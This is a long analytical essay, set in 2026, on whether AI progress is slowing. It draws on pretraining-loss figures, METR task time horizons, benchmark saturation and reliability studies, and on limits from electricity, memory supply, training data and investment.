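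Many researchers shared these doubts. For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them researchers, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Respondents could think this and still expect AGI to arrive by another route. Sutskever and LeCun both lead companies that are trying to develop what they think is missing, and Sutskever told Patel that he expected AI that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to 20 years. If they are right about the missing ideas, AGI may come later than the optimists think, but that does not mean it will never come.

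### Pretraining slowed down, then sped up

For two years outsiders could not check the reports about pretraining because the companies kept the figures secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released figures for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that prediction error is the best single guide to progress and that developers should share it as a basis for common safety standards.

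They largely confirm the reports of late 2024. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same error, although they were released almost three years apart. Anyone following only this measure would have concluded that OpenAI had stopped making progress.

But the models' abilities improved a great deal in those years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Their prediction errors were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining error can't reflect such a gain, because OpenAI measures it before reinforcement learning begins. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, found that three of four measures of ability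 accelerated at about the time reasoning models appeared. The trend stayed linear on the fourth, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

The critics of 2024 were therefore right about pretraining, but AI as a whole had not stalled. Mistaking a slowdown in one method for a stall in the whole field is one of the most common errors in this debate. Companies put their money and best researchers into whatever is working, so one method often slows while another improves rapidly.

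Progress in pretraining itself then recovered. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Pretraining error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

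People disagree about how much to read into the steeper line. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. If so, the fast decline comes from OpenAI catching up, and it should slow once the backlog is gone. The measurement may also be at fault. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the scores. Raschka would like to see the error plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would help to show whether OpenAI trained its models better or just used more compute.

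The catching-up explanation seems the most natural one for a single company's data, and comparable figures from Google and Anthropic would test it. But it doesn't support the view that pretraining has reached its limit, because if OpenAI was catching up, its slow years reflected problems inside the company more than a limit that every developer had reached. Whether AI is now speeding up its own development is a separate question, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's study of Anthropic found no strong diminishing returns so far.

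### How long a task can AI complete?

Prediction error is a poor guide to what a model can do for an employer. METR's time horizon is a better one, and its chart has become the most widely cited picture of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the system's successes and failures to find its time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long the professionals took, at which the system has a 50% chance of success.

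The curve has the form

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR estimated early in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of about 12 hours. A slope of 0.6 roughly matches its results. The formula then gives it a 40% chance on a task of 24 hours, and an 80% chance only on tasks of about 1.2 hours.

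A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for 12 hours, since AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of success on every 12-hour task. GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, had varied results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

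When METR introduced the measure, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) put the best models' horizon at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The latest paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

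The rise from 50 minutes to 27 hours is about five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months. This is only a rough check because the tasks changed during that time, but it agrees fairly well with METR's fit. The rise also bears on LeCun's calculation, because a model that could not recover from its errors would rarely finish METR's typical long task. Such a task is something like repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem.

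The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizon of any single model. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set METR used in early 2026 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). With so few long tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the horizon of Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Many of the human times are also estimates. When METR (2026) reviewed its own methods, it found that four-fifths of its estimated task lengths fall within a factor of four of the true value, and that leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%.

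Errors of this kind tend to affect all models similarly, so they move the whole trend line up or down but change its slope much less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty about human times included. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The check did not cover the possibility that METR's stronger testers tended to take the harder tasks. If they did, the true trend could be different.

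Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. As a result, the chart exaggerates progress in the years when the best models were passing through that easier range. This effect doesn't explain the rapid growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

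This doesn't look like a plateau. But the tasks are mostly self-contained computer work with clear instructions, and METR compares its human testers to a new employee or an outside contractor who doesn't know the project. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that posts sharing the chart often suggest AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. Results on these tasks alone can't support that conclusion.

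### When a benchmark wears out

A benchmark with a fixed set of questions can measure progress only until models answer nearly all of them. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, shows how quickly this can happen. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

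From now on a chart of Tier 4 scores will be almost flat, whatever happens to the models. People who don't know the chart's history can easily mistake this for a plateau in AI progress. Scores can also flatten well below 100%. If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%, and the last few points of "progress" may come from models that learned the errors. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of AI programming. According to Epoch's page on the benchmark, the company had found that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Readers who see flat scores should therefore check newer, harder tests before drawing conclusions about the models.

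Mathematicians can also test AI systems on unsolved problems, which have no answer key to leak and no maximum score. Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose prediction error was about 0.76. In November 2026 a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, announced the result on his blog and wrote that human experts had gone through and understood the proof.

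Computer scientists had also looked for decades for a deterministic method that finds the cheapest way to connect a network and runs in time proportional to the network's size. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one in late November and credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had also been open for decades, with a counterexample found by an internal version of its model Claude.

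These results are hard to reconcile with the view that present systems can only recombine what they have read. They don't refute Sutskever's point about learning from few examples, since a model may need enormous amounts of training before it can prove anything. Mathematics is also the subject where reinforcement learning should work best, because a program can check a proof. Someone who expects a plateau can still argue that it will come in work where answers are harder to check.

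### Dependable performance

Kelly and colleagues at Google instead tested AI models on questions that people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), they built a 544-question test from questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, and gave it to 18 models. On a single try, the best five answered between 96% and 98% correctly. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the average for those five fell to 86%.

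A small error rate can produce a drop of that size. A system that errs 3% of the time, independently on each try, gets five answers in a row right with probability 0.97⁵, which is also about 86%. In the invented benefits office where an official signs 600 recommendations a day, a 3% error rate would mean 18 wrong decisions. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had caused trouble before, so the figures are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use.

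Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped far less with these questions than with text, probably because reasoning can't restore a detail the model misread in the picture. Marcus's complaint that models fail unpredictably therefore still has some merit, even though his forecast that progress would hit a wall has held up poorly. Kelly and colleagues conclude more broadly that an ordinary benchmark measures the best a model can do and doesn't show how badly it can fail.

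Mistaking that ceiling for dependable performance is perhaps the most serious error an institution can make. METR's standard horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, a failure rate few employers would tolerate. With the slope and 12-hour horizon used above, the formula would put the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. The curve fits poorly at its extremes, so that figure isn't a reliable estimate, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. METR (2026) estimates that measuring them properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model could score at most 98% and would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

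Models are also weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR's November tests included a few such tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap between kinds of work may be narrowing.

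Results from real workplaces point the same way. A March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although the two models named in the title lead Epoch's overall index of ability.

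The writer Ramez Naam emphasises this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's estimate for the best models of September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That would put the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

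The size of these ratios depends on Naam's method. He reconstructed the 26.7 hours from an index of benchmark scores, and METR did not measure it directly. He also considers the objections that some tasks given to AI inside the companies may be impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be well ahead of both. Engineers who have already handed over the easy work will bring the model harder problems each month, which would hold the internal figure down even as the models improve. But these causes alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large, and it fits what Hong and METR found by other means.

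Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks would predict. If that continues, AI could go on setting records in mathematics and programming while the amount of office work it can safely do unchecked grows slowly. Four months of data from one company can't settle this, and the tasks its staff assigned were also changing. A better test would be to spend a year or two giving each new model the same sample of ordinary office work and counting how often somebody had to step in.

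## Checking whether electricity, chips and data can keep up

Improving AI with more compute requires enough electricity, chips and training text. People who doubt that AI will surpass human ability often expect one of these to run out. A reader can test such a claim by checking how fast use of that input is growing, how much is available, how long it takes to supply more, and what could replace it.

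Growth and supply together give a date. If AI uses a share s of the supply, and that use doubles every d years, it reaches the limit after

d × log₂(1 ÷ s)

years. A use that takes 2% of the supply and doubles every year gets there in 5.6 years. If the supply turns out to be twice as large as people thought, the date moves by only one year. Saying that there is "plenty" of something therefore means little without a growth rate.

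How much the date matters depends on lead times and substitutes. The last step is to compare the inputs, because only the scarcest one limits growth at any given time. When suppliers relieve that shortage, another input becomes the limit.

### A 16-gigawatt data centre

Analysts usually rank AI data centres by how much electrical power their computing equipment can draw. In November 2026 the largest was the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.04 gigawatts (GW), according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego draws about 0.8 GW on average. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarises a September 2026 finding that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

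At that rate, 1 GW would double four times in 40 months, reaching 16 GW in early 2030. Cooling and other equipment would add 20% to 40%, bringing the total to 19 to 22 GW. ITPro's *AI will chew through the same amount of energy as Japan* reports that the head of the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use as much electricity in 2030 as Japan does now. The IEA forecasts that they will use about 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) that year, which would put Japan's average load at about 108 GW. A single site would then draw about a fifth as much power as Japan.

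The biggest project that Epoch tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028, compared with about 3.6 GW if the ten-month trend held. But Epoch lists only projects already under construction, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A bigger site could still be finished by then, so the gap suggests a slowdown but doesn't prove one.

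Companies could also train one model across several data centres linked by optical fibre, so that no single site has to supply all the power. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that training a leading model could take 10 GW by 2030, while the largest American power plant can generate about 7 GW.

### The wait for a connection

A country can have enough electricity and still be unable to deliver it to a particular site by next year. The IEA (2026) reported in April that the wait for a grid connection is five to ten years in many places. A gas turbine can take around five years to arrive, and a transformer two to three. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects of all kinds are waiting in connection queues worldwide, although better grid technology and rule changes could connect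 up to 1,600 GW of them.

Queues for grid connections are a poor measure of what people will build. In Texas, requests from large users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, while the state's record demand is 85 GW. Munis (2026) reports in *'A bend in the trajectory'* that the energy analysts Wood Mackenzie counted 241 GW of planned data centres across the United States at the end of 2025, but only a third were under active development.

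Wood Mackenzie also found that developers added plans for 25 GW in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before. One of its analysts blamed utilities that could not build fast enough. The fall doesn't seem to have lasted. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that proposals for sites above 100 megawatts stayed at a record pace in the first half of 2026. The two counts cover different areas and project sizes, but one weak quarter is little evidence of a limit anyway, and a fall in completed sites would be better evidence.

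Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power. Slides by Kauf (2026) in *Key questions on energy and AI* show 47 GW of gas-fired projects planned at American data centres. Satellite images suggest that builders had started work on about a fifth of such projects, and in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* the IEA expects 15 to 27 GW to be running by 2030. A site that relies on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and swings in demand, and its turbines come from the same overstretched factories. Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days, but nitrogen dioxide pollution then spiked in nearby parts of Memphis.

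The price of electricity limits AI much less than the wait to get it. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its chips, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. Running one kilowatt around the clock uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year, which at an assumed 8 cents each costs about $700, or $3,500 over five years. If the price of electricity doubled, the cost of building the site and powering it for five years would rise by only about 7%. AI companies can therefore outbid most other users and afford batteries or nuclear contracts that a steelworks could not.

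They could also use the grid mainly when other demand is low. Ostrovsky reports that if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, the American grid would have 76 GW of spare capacity for them. He adds that they would already be doing this if it were easy.

Forecasts for 2030 differ widely. The IEA expects electricity use by data centres of all kinds to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. In its April report, it attributes around 465 TWh of the 2030 total to AI-focused data centres, an average load of 53 GW. Ostrovsky calculates that if present growth continues, AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 GW. Part of the gap arises because few sites run at full capacity all the time. The rest arises because the IEA starts from the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship, while Ostrovsky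 extends a trend.

For the next two or three years the IEA's method seems safer, because new servers can only come from factories that already exist or are being built. It may prove too cautious later, as the agency itself sees more room for a high outcome after 2030, once suppliers have expanded. *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that the agency's November outlook found that capacity at the large AI sites it monitors by satellite had grown tenfold in two years.

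Water limits data centres mostly at the local level. Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023. The country withdraws that much from its rivers, lakes and aquifers in less than an hour and a half. A large data centre can still strain the water supply in a dry county, and the power plants that supply it consume additional water. Developers can choose a wetter place or install closed cooling systems, which need little water but usually more electricity.

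### If the power stopped growing

Compute depends on how much power the chips draw and how many calculations they perform with it. Epoch AI finds that the power used to train leading models has been doubling every year, while the energy efficiency of the hardware improves by about 40% a year. If training runs stay the same length, compute grows by

2 × 1.4 = 2.8 times a year.

Freezing power at today's level would severely slow the growth of compute but not end it. If companies kept replacing old chips with new ones, compute would still grow by a factor of 1.4 a year. Over five years it would grow about fivefold, compared with about 170-fold without the limit.

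Epoch AI's records for single sites provide a check on the 40% figure for hardware efficiency. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity had doubled every seven months, growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. The record for power doubled every ten months, growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that computing per unit of power improved by about 43% a year, which is close to the 40% figure.

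Developers could also make training runs longer, but they couldn't keep doing so for many years. If runs started at three months and doubled in length every year, they would take two years by the third year, and rivals would probably release something better before one finished.

### The shortage of memory

An AI processor sits idle while it waits for data, so manufacturers mount stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory, right beside it. Joining these parts into one working unit is called advanced packaging. In 2025, packaging was one of the limits on the supply of AI chips. By the end of that year, the IEA reports, memory had become a binding constraint on AI servers.

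The leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes of this memory in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte also takes three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new chip factory takes around two years to bring into operation, so the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

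Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory makers can supply enough memory for at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. With cooling and other equipment, that is about 30 GW of data centre capacity. Epoch estimates that the world had roughly 30 GW of AI data centres at the end of 2025. Building at the maximum rate would bring the total to about 60 GW at the end of 2026 and 90 GW at the end of 2027, so annual growth would slow from about 100% to 50%.

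Memory is therefore the input most likely to limit the industry as a whole first in 2026 and 2027, though particular sites may be waiting for grid power. The effect on compute is milder than the shortage alone would suggest, because new chips do more computation per watt and engineers can shrink models to use less memory. High prices also give manufacturers a strong incentive to build more factories.

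Chips can be the scarcest input even where electricity is plentiful, as in China. American export controls keep the best chips and chipmaking machines from Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

### Bigger projects take longer

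Epoch AI argues that growth in compute will slow even if no input runs out, because larger projects need things that take longer to build. It calls the time from planning a project to putting the resulting model into use the lead time, and estimates how this changes with a company's total investment in compute:

| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
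| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | One to two years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | Two to three years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | Two years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | Four to five years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project's lead time. Investors don't know what the next model will earn, so they prefer to pay for one step and see the returns before deciding on another. Suppose a company scales up in three tenfold steps, one after another. Reaching a thousand times its original compute would take six years if each step took two, but nine if the steps took two, three and four. Epoch applied this reasoning to OpenAI, whose stock of compute was worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate the stock would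 reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times moved the estimate to about 2035.

The weak assumption is that lead times can't shrink much. xAI built Colossus in 122 days when similar projects usually took one to two years, and Epoch AI (2025) later found that builders can complete even gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less. Companies can also order the next site before the last one has earned anything, and they do so when falling behind worries them more than wasting money.

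The early evidence is mixed. The record for computing capacity kept doubling every seven months until mid-2026. But in Epoch AI's June list of projects, no site was due to break the record between July 2026 and October 2027, and the sites due by January 2028 implied a doubling time of about ten months. Such a slowdown would fit the argument, though projects started after June could fill the gap.

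### Running out of human text

Unlike electricity and chips, human writing can't be manufactured on demand. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose scaling law replaced OpenAI's first one, found that developers should increase model size and training text in roughly equal proportion. Since compute is proportional to model size times the amount of text, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text. If compute grows 2.8 times a year, the text should grow by the square root of that, about 1.7 times a year.

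*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This allows for poor-quality pages and for using the same text more than once. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If that amount grew 1.7-fold each year, a developer would use up 300 trillion tokens around 2030, or between about 2028 and 2032 across the whole range. Many developers bring the date forward by training small models on more text than Hoffmann's rule suggests, because such models are cheaper to run.

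One substitute for new human text is synthetic data, which is text that AI models write for training other models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that when each generation of a model learns only from the previous generation's output, rare facts and phrasings disappear first and the text eventually turns to nonsense. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models avoid this collapse if developers keep the original human text and add synthetic text to it. This shows that synthetic text can be safe to use, but not that it can teach a model as much as new human text.

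Reinforcement learning is the more important substitute for human text, because a model can keep generating attempts for as long as a program can check them. But it mostly shifts the shortage from text to compute, and therefore to power and chips. Human text supplies the right answer for every token, while a long attempt at a proof may supply only one verdict, right or wrong, at the end. Programs also cannot reliably check whether a ministry's plan was wise, and the records that might help, such as the files and messages of working organisations, are mostly private.

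The supply of text doesn't seem to have stopped any AI company from improving its models yet, given how quickly OpenAI's pretraining error has fallen since early 2026. Outsiders can't tell how much of that drop came from new data, since companies rarely disclose what they train on.

### A forecast for 2030, two years on

In August 2024 Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to work out all these limits at once. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates the largest training run that each constraint would allow by the end of the decade, as a multiple of the compute used for GPT-4:

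| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 | Since the study |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10,000 times GPT-4 | The largest site has passed 1 GW |
| Chip production | 50,000 times | Packaging ran short, then memory |
| Training data | 80,000 times | Companies rely more on reinforcement learning |
| Delays in signals between chips | 1,000,000 times | Other limits bind first |

The forecast for electricity has held up well so far. The study expected single sites of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and New Carlisle reached 1 GW more than three years early. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 5 GW in late 2028. At the slower pace implied by Microsoft's Wisconsin project, it would do so around the end of 2029. Sevilla and colleagues also identified packaging and memory as the likely bottlenecks for chips.

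Training runs have grown much less than the sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older Nvidia chips, equal to perhaps 8,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. Epoch expected Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, nearly 140 times as many. Yet Ostrovsky puts a recent leading training run at around 10²⁶ calculations, only about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. His figure is rounded and companies keep the real figures secret, but even if his were ten times too low, training runs would still have grown less than the sites. Much of the new hardware serves customers or runs experiments. At three companies Epoch examined, final training runs took less than a quarter of the compute used for research and development.

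To reach 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute by 2030, training runs would have to grow about 2,000-fold from Ostrovsky's figure. If the largest sites kept growing for four more years at the rate seen up to mid-2026, they would grow about 115-fold. Developers now look unlikely to go as far by 2030 as the study said would be feasible. That shortfall is weak evidence of a physical barrier, because developers have found other uses for their chips.

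### What could stop the growth

Exponential growth in electricity use cannot last long. If the record for power use at a single site kept doubling every ten months, it would pass 4,000 GW in about ten years. The IEA's forecast implies that the whole world will use an average of about 3,600 GW in 2030. The trend must end by the mid-2030s at the latest, and will probably end well before then, when companies can no longer pay for the next doubling.

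Most of the limits described so far would only slow growth, because people can build more turbines, power lines and memory factories given a few years and enough money. A sudden stop is more likely to come from the chip supply. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A war over Taiwan could cut off new AI chips for years, since nobody can replace those factories quickly.

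Chipmakers have already come through a smaller shock. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need for cooling, until the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants. The IEA reports that manufacturers kept producing chips by drawing on their stocks and buying from other suppliers. Even if chip production stopped completely, existing data centres would keep running. The world's total compute would stop growing, then shrink slowly as chips failed.

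### Getting more from the same compute

AI systems could keep improving even then, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer calculations. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which is equivalent to multiplying the available compute by 2.8 each year. Researchers call the combined effect of more compute and better methods "effective compute".

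Effective compute doubles three times a year, which is roughly eightfold growth. Growth in power contributes one doubling, hardware efficiency about half a doubling, and better algorithms one and a half. On these figures, if power stopped growing, effective compute would still double twice a year, or grow fourfold.

That estimate probably overstates how fast algorithms would improve. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a freeze in compute would slow their work too. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the gains up to 2023 came from changes that help more as models get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If compute stopped growing, some of those gains would stop as well. If algorithms then improved at half their past rate, effective compute would still grow about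 2.4-fold a year, though that is far below eightfold.

Efficiency gains rarely reduce the industry's total use of electricity, because companies use them to run larger models and serve more customers. Google's electricity consumption rose by more than 140% between 2021 and 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth*, even as its equipment improved. But the IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If the first system able to do a benefits official's job used far too much power to be practical, three years at that rate would cut its consumption to a thousandth. Physical limits can therefore delay by years the point at which AI can first do a kind of work, but they are much less likely to keep that AI scarce afterwards.

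## Checking whether the money can keep up

Suppliers can relieve most shortages of power and chips if somebody pays them to, so scaling also depends on how long the money lasts. Most of that money is capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) puts the combined forecasts of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $720 billion to $740 billion for the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent more than $210 billion of it between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier.

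The table compares the forecasts with each company's free cash flow, the cash left from its business after capital expenditure. The cash and cloud figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese review of the latest company results.

| Company | Capital expenditure forecast for 2026 | Free cash flow, July–September | Growth in cloud revenue over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | 39% |
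| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | 103% |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | +$18.6 billion | 48% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | Not applicable |

Some of this money goes on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The companies have given few figures for their 2027 plans, though Amazon expects a significant increase. Goldman Sachs forecasts $1.2 trillion for the five largest American builders, according to البيان's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026). Morgan Stanley forecasts $1.6 trillion for eight companies, according to Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion*.

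### Where the money comes from

For years the big technology companies could pay for their data centres out of profits from advertising, software and online shopping, but those profits no longer cover the spending. The free cash flow of the four companies adds up to about −$26 billion for the quarter. Alphabet's payment of a $5.2 billion European fine lowered that total, while late deliveries of data centre capacity from outside suppliers raised it by keeping Microsoft's spending below plan. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, expects the gap to force choices that will hurt shareholders. The rating agency S&P expects the six largest builders to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. A recession that cut advertising budgets would make the shortfall worse.

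Companies can borrow to fill the gap. AI companies with good credit ratings issued $75 billion of bonds in September and October 2025, compared with an average of $32 billion a year over the previous decade, according to Storm's essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*. The bank JPMorgan had calculated that cash flow and high-grade bonds could probably cover the $700 billion that data centres needed in 2026, but that the more than $1.4 trillion needed in 2030 would exceed what markets could then supply. Forecasts for 2027 are already close to the 2030 figure. Lenders may stop because they doubt that a borrower can repay, or because they already hold too much debt from one industry.

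Companies that develop models also depend on outside investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering ever, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The new shareholders have little say in how Anthropic spends the money, because one special share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). But investors who lose confidence can still sell their shares and refuse to buy more. OpenAI is already struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even though it has lowered both the amount it wants and the valuation, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

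Chip suppliers are the last big source, and they have plenty to invest. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Of the revenue, $107.6 billion came from data centres. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). It has put some of its profits into customers such as OpenAI and the data centre company CoreWeave, which then buy its chips. This money would probably disappear when the customers needed it most, because a fall in chip sales would reduce Nvidia's profits too.

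Because Nvidia's prices are so high, a fall in spending would also reduce the growth of compute by less than the dollar figures suggest. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so its products cost roughly a quarter of their price to make. If demand collapsed, it could halve its prices and still cover that cost, and buyers would get twice as many chips for their money.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

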